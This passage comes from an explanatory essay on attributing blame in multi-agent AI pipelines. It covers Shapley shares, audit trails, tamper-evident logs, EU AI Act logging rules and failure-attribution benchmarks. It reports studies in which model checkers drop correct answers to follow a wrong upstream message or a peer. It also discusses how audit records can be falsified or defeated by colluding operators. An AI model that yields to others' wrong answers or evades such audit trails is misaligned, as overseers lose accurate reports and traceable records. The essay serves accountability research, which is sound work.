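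If three faults are all necessary for the harm, it happens only when the last one occurs. Each fault comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a 1/3 share. The table compares these shares with the degree of responsibility.

| Failure | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Three faults, all necessary | 1 each | 1/3 each |
| Two readers err, either error is enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
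| Two readers err, either error is enough, and a checker misses it | Readers 1/2 each, checker 1 | Readers 1/6 each, checker 2/3 |

In the last row, the checker gets four times the share of either reader because the refusal could have happened without one of the misreadings, but not without the missed check.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. It also reports that Ferey and Dehez applied the value in 2016 to lawsuits in which the damage each person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that it gave reasonable results. According to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), however, the shares measure each party's responsibility relative to the others in the same model and should not be compared between models. A provider assigned 1/3 of the blame for one failure and 1/2 for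 another did not necessarily behave worse in the second.

Many people will dislike the consequence that adding a checker who fails lowers the originator's share of responsibility. If a misreading leads straight to a refusal, the provider of the reader has the whole share. With one failed check after the misreading, the provider has 1/2, and with two, 1/3, even though the reader is just as bad as before.

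This argument has some merit. By adding a check, the office took on a task that could have spared the applicant the loss, and it failed at that task. If the loss is fixed and more parties could have prevented it, each can reasonably ask to pay less. But the reduction is fair only if the check could have caught the error. If a clerk who had no way to query the summary counts as a separate party, the office can reduce everyone else's share by employing more people to click "confirm".

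The split also depends on whether we count steps or owners. Suppose the provider owns the reader, the office owns two checks, and all three fail. Counting steps, the provider pays 1/3 and the office 2/3. Counting owners, they pay half each. Counting steps can discourage checking, because an office that adds a second check in good faith pays more if it fails than an office that never added one. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) finds more generally that assigning blame by Shapley value does not reliably give agents an incentive to perform better. The Banzhaf index, a related measure that averages over groups of agents rather than orders, may blame them too much. The paper's own method avoids both faults but tends to blame agents too little.

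Reducing the originator's share as more checks fail seems acceptable for splitting a bill between owners, as long as only checks that could have stopped the error count. But that share is a bad guide to how much criticism the originator deserves or how urgently the provider should fix the reader. The originator's degree of responsibility is more useful for those purposes, because it stays at 1 however many necessary checks fail afterwards. Where the law allows an injured person to recover the whole loss from one wrongdoer, the applicant doesn't have to wait for the owners to agree on a split.

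### The cheapest place to stop an error

Economists who study law often ask who could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, rather than who was at fault. They argue that this party, called the cheapest cost avoider, should bear the loss because it will then have a reason to prevent the next one.

Suppose that 2% of readings are wrong, that each error causes harm worth 400, and that a check costs 0.50 per application and catches 80% of errors. The check prevents harm in 1.6% of applications, which saves an average of 6.40 per application, or 5.90 after the cost of the check. The check would break even if one reading in 640 were wrong.

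Suppose the provider could halve the error rate by spending 3.00 per application on a better reader. That would save 4.00, a net gain of 1.00, so the office is the cheaper avoider. Once the office has added the check, the better reader would save only another 0.80, which is less than its 3.00 cost.

However, the harm falls on the applicant, while the office pays for the check. Unless the office has to bear the 400, it saves 0.50 by skipping the check. The rule can also place responsibility on the victim. An applicant who sees 24,000 in the letter can spot the mistake more easily than any clerk and report it with a phone call. Leaving the loss with the applicant would still be wrong if many people never understand the letter, or go without money for weeks while the office corrects the mistake. The calculation should include these problems, but an office that wants a favourable answer can easily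 leave them out.

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) shows why charging each party only for the loss it causes directly can lead to much larger total losses than necessary. In the paper's model, a disruption forces a firm to cancel a contract, which forces the next firm to cancel one, and so on. The first firm can choose between a cancellation that costs slightly more than 1 and ends there, and one that costs 1 but starts a long series of further losses of 1 each. If it pays only for the direct loss, it chooses the second, and the waste has no upper limit because the series can be any length.

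Their remedy charges every firm a fixed fraction of the total loss, whatever path the disruption takes. The weights they recommend coincide with a Shapley value and give the first firm the largest fraction. Even firms that the disruption never reached pay something, which makes sense as an incentive but hardly as a judgement of blame. The theorem also excludes networks in which every path runs through the same intermediate firm, so it doesn't cover a straight five-step pipeline. The warning about direct losses still applies. If step 1's owner pays nothing for what happens downstream, sending on a doubtful figure will always be cheaper than asking the applicant for a better scan.

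The best place for a check depends on how much later steps obscure the error. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote up and reviewed answers about company accounts, planting 346 wrong numbers straight after the first agent. A language model working without the sources flagged 72.0% of the errors at that point but only 50.9% in the final output, because by then a wrong cost figure had become a growth rate and a confident paragraph about the company's difficulties.

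The next test used automatic checks that compared numbers with reference data. The checks after the first, second and third agents caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. With all three in place, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 60.7% with no checks and 58.4% with a single check at the end.

Singh and Pawar's design did not let the end check send anything back for correction. An end check that could stop a report would have done better. The three early checks caught mostly the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have caught about 89%, but they caught 76.9%, barely more than the first one alone. For the benefits office, this suggests that one good comparison with the scan straight after step 1 would work better than several checks of the summary. Even when a check caught an error, the error was not always corrected. In 87 of 266 interventions,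 the check removed the wrong number but the next agent failed to put in the right one.

### A pipeline that assigns blame by rule

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tried to automatically assign every failure to a step. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic sees both and gives the final answer. Barrak ran three models in eight arrangements on 673 questions about code, logic and school-exam subjects, and compared each step's answer with the correct one to calculate the step's rates of repair and harm.

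| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak's repair rates do not support the paper's contrast between Claude as an excellent executor and Gemini as a weak corrector. The rates match repair counts divided by all runs on the exam questions, including those where the input was already right, so a step that receives few errors can't score highly. Claude's 10.01%, for example, is 79 repairs in 789 runs. GPT-4o was the worst planner, with 40% of its exam answers wrong. Claude worked from GPT-4o's proposals in one of its three arrangements as executor, but Gemini never had to correct them in that role.

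Later steps often repaired errors when there were many to repair. GPT-4o's proposals were wrong in 213 of 526 exam runs, but only about 84 final answers were wrong. The later steps must therefore have repaired at least 129 of the 213 wrong proposals, or about 60%.

If the final answer is wrong, Barrak's algorithm works backwards:

1. If the executor was right and the critic wrong, the origin is the critic.
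2. Otherwise, if the planner was right and the executor wrong, the origin is the executor.
3. In every other case, the origin is the planner.

The last line is too broad. Suppose the correct answer is A, the planner proposes B, and the executor ignores B and answers D, which the critic repeats. The algorithm records the planner as the origin, although B never reached the final answer. If the executor would have answered D whatever the planner proposed, the planner did not cause the error and its degree of responsibility is 0. The algorithm cannot detect this because it compares answers with the truth and does not test what would have happened with a different proposal. Barrak's finding that most failures begin with the planner therefore partly results from the rule.

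The algorithm also uses the simplest form of the origin rule, so it never counts a critic that passes on a wrong answer as the origin of the error.

The figures for the three models are of little use now, because the models are old and the paper calls the second one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its text but Claude Sonnet 4 in its tables. Recording repair and harm at each step is still a good idea, if repairs are counted as a share of wrong inputs and harms as a share of correct ones.

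### Checkers that give up a correct answer

To apply any of these methods, we need to know whether a later step could have stopped the error. A language model doing the checking can miss an error even when it has the right evidence.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a single handoff much like the one to step 4. A model answered questions from evidence, with or without a message containing another model's answer. Of 2,667 answers that were correct with the evidence alone, 297 (11.1%) became wrong when the message was added. In the worst combination of model and task, the rate was 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these reversals, and in 77 the model gave the same wrong answer as the message.

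Telling the model to prioritize the evidence, labelling the message as unverified, and letting the model answer before it saw the message all failed to help. Deleting wrong messages recovered some accuracy, but deleting correct ones lowered it by more than 20 percentage points on the tasks tested, so a designer would need a good way to tell which messages are wrong before deleting any.

Agents that debate each other have the same weakness. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, then asked them again about the ones they disagreed on. About 37% of answers changed when the agents reconsidered alone, so a change after a discussion does not prove that the discussion caused it. The researchers therefore looked at answers that had survived reconsideration. Of the 1,466 correct ones, agents switched 295 (20%) to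 a peer's wrong answer after seeing what their peers had said.

But agents switched from a wrong answer to a peer's correct one in 349 cases. They had a correct peer for only about 920 of their stable wrong answers, so they switched in roughly 38% of the cases where they could have. A method that discouraged agents from following their peers reduced both kinds of switch and did not detectably improve accuracy. These rates come from disputed questions and an old model, so they do not measure the error rate of an ordinary pipeline.

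Agreement among agents at the end of a debate is weak evidence that they are right. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed in 1,963 cases and ended up unanimous but wrong in 469 of them (23.9%).

Sharing a duty might also make each agent less likely to act on it, as people sometimes leave a problem for others to report. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with agents in a simulated six-step supply chain. Some were told that the duty to flag problems was theirs alone, and others that they shared it. Arslan expected shared responsibility to do more damage as more companies took part, but the planned test found no such effect with either of the two models. The groups differed by a paragraph of instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how clerks with jobs and managers would behave.

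If the office replaces the clerk with a model, showing the model the scan next to the figure 24,000 is risky. It would be safer for the model to read the scan without seeing the earlier figure, and for a simple program to compare the two readings. A manager who knows about these experiments and still chooses the first design is more to blame than one who could not have known about them, even if the applicant receives the same letter in both cases.

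## What the trail must record

How much blame an owner deserves depends on what they could see and what they were supposed to do at the time. A refusal letter doesn't show this, so an investigator needs a trail, which is a stored record of a run that lets someone reconstruct its steps (engineers also call it a trace). A list of outputs is often enough to find a wrong figure, but deciding who should answer for it also requires a record of each step's full input, the source of each claim, the versions of models and instructions, calls to outside tools, any uncertainty a step reported, who acted on whose authority, and which checks were due and whether anyone did them.

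### The record of a refusal

In the benefit case, the trail for steps 1 to 4 might look like this. The scores, versions and job titles are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Step 1 (reading) | Step 2 (summary) | Step 3 (rule) | Step 4 (confirmation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Scan 17 | The file, with "24,000, low confidence" | The summary | The refusal, the summary and a link to scan 17 |
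| Output | "24,000, low confidence" | "The applicant earns 24,000 a month" | Refuse | Refusal confirmed |
| Source of the figure | Scan 17, income line | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| Version in use | Reader 4.2 | March model, prompt 7 | Rule 12, "refuse above 3,000" | Work instruction 5 |
| Tool calls | None | Fetched the file, succeeded | None | None, link not opened |
| Stated uncertainty | Score 0.58, mark if below 0.90 | None | None | None |
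| Authority | Provider, under contract to the office | Head of case systems, who approved prompt 7 | Head of benefits, who approved rule 12 | Clerk, whom the head of benefits allows to send cases back |
| Checks | Mark doubtful readings: done | None due | None due | Compare income with scan: due, skipped (9 seconds spent, 60 allowed) |

Most of the questions about responsibility now have an answer that someone can look up.

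| Question | Entry that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the false figure enter? | Step 1's input and output | At the reading |
| Did the warning reach step 2? | Step 2's input | Yes |
| Did anyone tell step 2 to keep warnings? | The text of prompt 7 | No |
| Who approved that wording? | Step 2's authority | The head of case systems |
| Did step 3 have a reason to doubt the figure? | Step 3's input | Only its size |
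| Did step 4 owe a check? | Work instruction 5 | Yes |
| Could the clerk have done it? | The link, the time allowed, the power to send cases back | Yes, unless the queue made 60 seconds unrealistic |

The trail must record step 2's input, which is easy to leave out because step 1's output already contains the mark. The program that carries data between the two steps could have passed on the figure without the mark. Outputs alone would show a marked figure leaving step 1 and an unmarked one leaving step 2, whether the mark was lost in the connection or in the summary. Those two faults may have different owners.

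The office also has to keep old versions of its prompt. If it stores only the current one, and somebody adds "keep all warnings" after the complaint, an investigator who reads that prompt next to the summary will think the model didn't follow its instructions.

The trail must record each confidence score together with the threshold applied to it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk and goes through because reviews start at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator has to ask whether the model scored it badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment, and different teams may own the model and the threshold. Solozobov, an independent researcher, reasons from system designs and has not tested the scheme on real failures, but the case for recording the threshold hardly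 depends on such a test.

Skipped checks are harder to record because they leave no output, so the system has to know in advance that a check was due. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), allows for this by counting an expected change that does not occur as an event. The record of a completed check should also identify what the checker examined. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the versions of the work and the checker, and to the environment of the run. Otherwise, somebody could rewrite the summary after step 4 and the confirmation would appear to cover the new text.

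Solozobov concedes that trace data cannot distinguish a real human review from a ceremonial one. A nine-second review with the scan unopened is good evidence that the review was ceremonial. But a clerk who opens each scan and waits a minute without reading it leaves the same entries as one who reads it.

### What an investigator loses without inputs

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these entries help. They ran three systems built on language models on research questions, web tasks and software repairs, and recorded every model request and reply. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. Three people with experience debugging such systems agreed on the step and the agent responsible for each failure. The resulting collection is called TraceElephant.

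Each TraceElephant trail has metadata about the whole run: the task, the agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code. It also has a record for each step, with the step number, the agent's name, everything the agent received and produced, and the name, arguments, result and status of any tool it called.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step, first with the whole trail and then with parts of it missing. They also gave the model the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results, and let it look up entries as needed.

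| What the model could consult | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trail | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| No inputs or metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The pattern was the same when the model instead received everything at once, with step accuracy falling from 0.28 to 0.16. The 76% improvement reported in the paper is the relative gain from 0.17 to 0.30. Measured as a loss from the full trail, the same gap is 43%.

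Inputs and metadata seem to overlap, probably because an agent's input often repeats its instructions. Removing inputs lowers the model's score by 0.11 and removing metadata lowers it by 0.07, but removing both lowers it by only 0.13. An organisation that can store only one of them should store the inputs. It should still expect to need an investigator, since the model picked the wrong step in seven out of ten failures even with the full trail.

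People also have trouble attributing failures when inputs are missing. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark that stores only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them. This is their own judgment of a rival benchmark, so I would put more weight on the experiment.

The metadata also helps when a later step should have caught the first mistake. If a later step had the explicit job of catching that mistake and missed it, TraceElephant's annotators named the later step instead. In the benefit case, that would be step 4. Nobody can apply this rule unless the trail records who was supposed to check what.

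### Connecting the entries

Someone must be able to follow the 24,000 from the letter back to the scan, so the trail's entries must be linked as well as accurate. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It describes entities (such as a document or a figure), activities (such as a reading) and agents (people, organisations or software), and defines standard relations between them. In the benefit case, these relations would link the figure to the reading that generated it, the reading to the scan it used and the program that carried it out, and that program to the office it acted for.

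PROV works well for tracing where information came from, but less well for finding what was lost. The link between step 1's reading and step 2's summary records that the summary derives from the reading, which is true whether or not the summary kept the mark. An investigator has to compare the two texts to notice the loss, so the links are of little use unless the office has kept the texts.

Engineers use a related technique, distributed tracing, to find which of many connected programs slowed down or broke a request. The first program gives the request an identifier. Every program passes the identifier on in its own message and records which step called it. Someone can later collect the entries from all the programs and arrange them as a tree. Another W3C standard, Trace Context, defines how programs pass these identifiers on.

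Ordinary tracing shows which program called which, but not who had authorised the call. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose to add this. Their architecture has three layers:

1. Each participant, whether a user, an agent or an outside service, produces records of its own behaviour.
2. A shared context travels with every message. It contains the trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event, and the identities of the actor and of whoever the actor represents.
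3. Participants can add cryptographic evidence of where a record came from, and register it with an independent log. This layer is optional.

The trail must record conversations with users (including approvals), actions, delegations and changes in permission. Delegation records state who gave what authority to whom, within what limits and until when. By putting the permission changes in order, an auditor can tell what anyone was allowed to do at a given moment. In the benefit case, they would show whether the clerk already had the power to send cases back on the day of the refusal or received it only after the complaint.

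Because Kuehlewind and Birkholz do not trust the agent to describe itself, they want a separate service to store its records and the service receiving a call to record the request it actually received. They admit that the design cannot help if the receiving service records nothing, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

The proposal is far from being a standard. It is an internet draft, a working document that engineers submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. This first version dates from May 2026, expires on 19 November 2026, and is intended only for "informational" status. The field names in its examples are placeholders until further specifications define them.

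### Protecting the record and running it again

An office that faces a complaint has a motive to edit its trail. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a changed text will almost certainly have a different one. With each entry *e*ₙ, the log stores

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes the second entry, *h*₂ and every later fingerprint no longer match.

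The office could still rewrite the whole log and recompute every fingerprint, so it has to leave a fingerprint with somebody else beforehand. With a transparency log, an independent operator adds the fingerprint to a list that can only grow and returns a receipt. The office then cannot deny that the entry existed in that form. Kuehlewind and Birkholz pair this with attestation, which is evidence about the software that produced a record and how that software was configured at the time.

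None of this makes an entry true. If the clerk's screen records "scan compared" whenever someone clicks "confirm", even a flawless chain will preserve a false entry when nobody compared the scan.

A replayable environment goes further than a stored record by letting an investigator restart a run at a chosen step and change something, such as giving step 2 a prompt that mentions warnings. Chen and colleagues supplied one for each TraceElephant trail. Their method proposed up to three suspect steps, corrected the input of each, and checked the next three steps for improvement. They stopped after three because language models can answer the same input differently each time, and these chance differences build up over a run. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the method traced about seven more of the 220 failures to the correct step. That is a small gain for the effort of keeping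 a working copy of every system, although the test was narrow.

Replay is also limited as evidence. Solozobov separates the information needed to repeat a decision from the information needed to evaluate it. Step 3 will refuse this applicant every time it runs, which proves that the rule works, but not that the office should have applied it to a figure nobody had compared with the scan.

### What European law requires

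Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology association, lists three purposes for these logs: to detect risks and significant modifications, to let providers monitor their systems after deployment, and to let deployers monitor them in use, as Article 26 requires. Providers must keep the logs they control under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets a minimum of six months unless other law sets a different period.

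These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A European office that decides benefit claims with AI would probably have to meet the December 2027 date.

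Technical standards will supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging, and CEN's draft refers to it and adapts it to the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that CEN's draft had gone out for comment. In July, *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed both as under development. The planned publication date for CEN's standard is 30 May 2027, which would leave organisations about six months to adapt. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, organisations that follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

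A log that satisfies these rules may still contain little about one refusal. CEN's draft explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct enough to verify that a system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The scan reader would pass that test, because marking doubtful figures is what its provider sold it to do. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that VDE summarised calls mainly for details of errors and how the system handled them, plus context such as timestamps and component names, but in the benefit case every program ran without an error message. VDE mentions a duty to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd.

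### What a full trail costs

Storage is usually the smallest cost, but full inputs can take up much more space than outputs. Suppose a run has 29 steps, and each step writes 8 kilobytes and receives everything written before it. The outputs total 232 kilobytes and the inputs about 3.2 megabytes, 14 times as much. Storing each text once and referring to it afterwards removes most of the repetition.

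Solozobov describes a cheaper scheme that keeps a full record of some decisions and a light record of others. But if the office keeps full records for a random 1 in 20 applications, a disputed application has a 95% chance of not having one. The office would do better to keep full records of every application until the time for appeals has passed, and thin them out then.

A detailed trail conflicts with privacy. The trail of a benefit application contains the applicant's income and perhaps their illnesses, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Under the ISO/IEC draft, organisations should store long term only what regulation or other law requires. But under CEN's draft, they would keep logs of irreversible harm until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take years. TraceElephant offers little guidance here, because its trails come from public test tasks and contain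 no real users' data.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering only a fingerprint of sensitive text with outside logs. This protects a long conversation but not a short field such as monthly income. There are so few plausible incomes that anyone could compute the fingerprint of each and find the match, unless the office mixes in a long random secret first. A trace identifier that crosses several organisations can also reveal how large a workflow is and who took part, so they would let an organisation replace the earlier part of the chain with an opaque code that only it can translate.

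Trade secrets cause a sharper conflict, because providers least want to hand over the prompts, designs and code that improved attribution in the TraceElephant test. A provider could reasonably compromise by registering a fingerprint of its prompt when it uses the prompt, and showing the text only to an auditor after a failure. This keeps the prompt secret unless there is a failure, and prevents the provider from swapping it later.

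Finally, the logs may go unread. An opinion piece in the Observer estimates that a person can read the output of five agents and sample that of 30, but that with 300 nobody is reading everything. The office can still use unread logs to settle a complaint, but to prevent one it needs a program that searches them. The program could look for every case in which step 1 marked a figure and step 2's summary has no mark. That search would have found this applicant's case before the letter went out.

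### When both sides have a complete log

In a variant of the benefit case, the scan reader writes the income in one field and its confidence in another, and a small connecting program copies only the income field to step 2. The provider's log shows that the reader sent "24,000, low confidence", while the office's log shows that step 2 received "24,000". Both logs are complete and accurate, but neither records that the connecting program dropped the warning.

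Jarmak points out that instrumentation can record failures inside components but miss failures at the boundaries between them. The Observer piece gives a hypothetical example in which a chain of medical agents delivers the wrong drug to a patient's door. Each company can show that its own system worked, but none has recorded what passed between the systems.

Better logging can at least show where the data was lost. If step 2 returned a fingerprint of what it received, and step 1 compared this with what it sent, the mismatch would be visible at once. Fault would still be unclear, because the provider can say it supplied the confidence score and the office can say it never knew the second field existed. The trail lacks a statement, written before the run, of what this handoff must carry and who owns the connection. The draft ISO/IEC standard is unlikely to supply one. According to VDE, it imposes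 no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still record different things about the same handoff.

Companies also have little reason to fill the gap themselves. The Observer piece argues that a record of the handoff would show who was to blame, and each company would rather blame the next. It predicts that the businesses that carry the liability will push for such records through their purchasing terms. The benefits office is well placed to do this, since it pays for the scan reader and will have to explain the refusal regardless of who lost the mark.

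## Finding the step where the error entered

Even if the benefits office has a complete trail, including a record of what passed between its own programs and the provider's, someone still has to read it and identify the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. Engineers call this failure attribution. It takes a few minutes when there are five steps, but some systems run for more than a hundred, so researchers have tried to use language models for it. To measure how well a model does, they need to know the right answer, which they have defined in different ways.

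### Three definitions of the responsible step

Most later studies use a definition from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which also presents the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark contains logs of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each task. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system with a fixed set of specialised agents.

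Their target is the decisive error, an error whose correction alone would have turned the failed run into a success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let *τ*(*i*, *t*) be the run that results from correcting the mistake of agent *i* at step *t*. The decisive errors of a failed run are

*C*(*τ*) = {(*i*, *t*) : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*i*, *t*)) = 0},

and the responsible step is the earliest one in this set,

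*t*₀ = min {*t* : (*i*, *t*) ∈ *C*(*τ*)}.

In the benefit case, suppose step 3 would have paused a marked application and the clerk at step 4 could have opened the scan. A correct reading at step 1, a summary at step 2 that kept the mark, or a proper check at step 4 would each have prevented the refusal. The set therefore contains steps 1, 2 and 4, and the definition selects step 1. Each of these steps had a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but the definition leaves out steps 2 and 4.

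Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes almost any early slip decisive. If someone had put the wrong date on the file before step 1, correcting it and having everyone afterwards act correctly would make the run succeed, so the harmless date would count as the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. That rules out the date, but leaves some failures with no decisive error. If two programs misread the scan, and either misreading is enough for a refusal, correcting only one does not prevent the refusal.

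For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

*t*₀ = min {*t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails}.

The answer in the benefit case now depends on what the later steps were able to do.

- If the clerk could open the scan and send the case back, failure became inevitable only when the clerk confirmed the refusal, so the answer is step 4.
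- If the clerk had no way to question the summary, but step 3 would have paused a marked case, the answer is step 2.
- If neither safeguard existed, the answer is step 1.

The scan reader did exactly the same thing in all three versions.

The formula doesn't account for duties, which is why the annotators' rule about a step's explicit job matters. Under the formula alone, an employee at step 5 who could have looked at the scan before sending the letter would be responsible for the refusal, and few people would accept that.

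*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a single right answer and introduces a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts each went through 289 runs and marked every step they thought wrong, giving a reason and a better action. The benchmark ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them. If all three experts marked step 1 in the benefit case, two marked step 4, and one marked step 2, all three steps would be correct answers, in that order of priority.

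| Definition | Answer in the benefit case | Does a step that repeats the error answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | Step 1 | No, if correcting the origin would have saved the run |
| Missed recovery (Chen and colleagues) | Step 4, if the clerk could open the scan | Yes, if its job was to catch the error, and the origin step then does not |
| Set of plausible steps (In and colleagues) | Steps 1, 4 and 2, by number of votes | Yes, if at least one expert thinks it acted wrongly |

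Choosing a definition therefore also decides whether carriers are responsible. The earliest decisive error is the origin rule with a test for causation added. A company could truthfully sell the office an attribution tool with a high score on Who&When, but in every case like this one the tool would attribute the error to the scan reader, because Who&When assigns ties to the earliest step. The missed-recovery rule has the opposite bias, since it clears the originator whenever someone else has the job of checking. MP-Bench can name both, but it ranks steps by votes, and a step with three votes is not three times as blameworthy as a step with one.

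### How far experts agree

The choice of definition would matter less if experts agreed about most failures. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it, or 27 minutes per failure. Each marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, and checked each other's work. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators often found mistakes by several agents and had to select the most severe, which can be subjective. The formula selects the earliest decisive mistake, so some of the labels may be based on a slightly different criterion.

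Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the annotators agreed before any discussion. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones, so the initial step labels were slightly below his minimum. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the protocol divided the runs among the three annotators for the first round, and alpha can be calculated only from runs that more than one person labelled.

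MP-Bench shows the most disagreement. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. Pairs of experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, according to In and colleagues. This is consistent with these counts, which imply that an average pair differed on 56% of the marked steps.

These experts, however, were instructed to judge whether each action was correct and to mark every occurrence of a repeated kind of failure. They did not have to say which step decided the outcome. Two experts can disagree about many small mistakes and still agree about the one that mattered. In the benefit case, one might mark step 5 because the letter doesn't explain how to appeal, and another might not, while both blame step 1 for the refusal. The 60% figure shows that experts have different standards for a good action. The first-round agreement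 in TraceElephant is better evidence of how often they would blame different steps for the outcome.

### Reading the log

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of getting a model to read a log, mostly with GPT-4o.

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time, decides whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
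- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The paper's best method for finding the agent was reading the whole log, which identified the agent in 53.5% of cases but the step in only 8.7%. Going through the log step by step was the best method for finding the step, with 14.2% for the step and 32.1% for the agent. Each figure is an average over four settings: short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

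Binary search can find the faulty step among 16 with only four judgements, but all four have to be right. If each is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the search succeeds in 0.8⁴ of cases, or about 41%. With 128 steps, it needs seven judgements and succeeds in about 21%. To reach 90% on 16 steps, each judgement would have to be right more than 97% of the time. Making each judgement three times and taking the majority would raise the 41% to about 64%, but only if the three answers were independent, and a model that misreads a log once will probably misread it again.

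The question of which half contains the error may also have no good answer. If the benefit log is split after step 2, both halves contain a fault. A model that chooses the second half because of the clerk discards the first half and doesn't examine the scan again.

Checking step by step has a different weakness, because a false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, it has a 66% chance of reaching a mistake at step 9, but only an 8% chance of reaching one at step 50. This probably helps explain why step accuracy fell as logs grew longer. For logs of 93 to 130 steps, the step accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

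Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods by having the model name an agent from the whole log and then examine only that agent's steps. On the long logs, this found the right step in 12.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for going step by step, but it used almost nine times as much text as reading the log once.

Their result that step-by-step reading is best for finding the responsible step did not hold on TraceElephant, where reading the whole log found the step in 28.1% of cases and going step by step found it in 16.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that their logs became too long for the model when it read them in growing portions. In the Magentic-One runs, their best method for reading a stored log found 52% of the responsible steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until something fails much later. An investigator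 who relies on such a tool would therefore do worst on early errors, which matter most under the origin rule.

### Following the error through a graph

A log lists steps in the order they ran, but step 16 may have used output from step 3 and nothing from step 15. Some newer methods therefore begin by working out which earlier steps each step used.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, built a method called CHIEF that works in three stages:

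1. A language model divides the log into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and produced, and draws links between steps that share data.
2. For each subtask, the model writes down what success would have looked like. It then works backwards from the end and keeps the subtasks, agents and steps that fall short.
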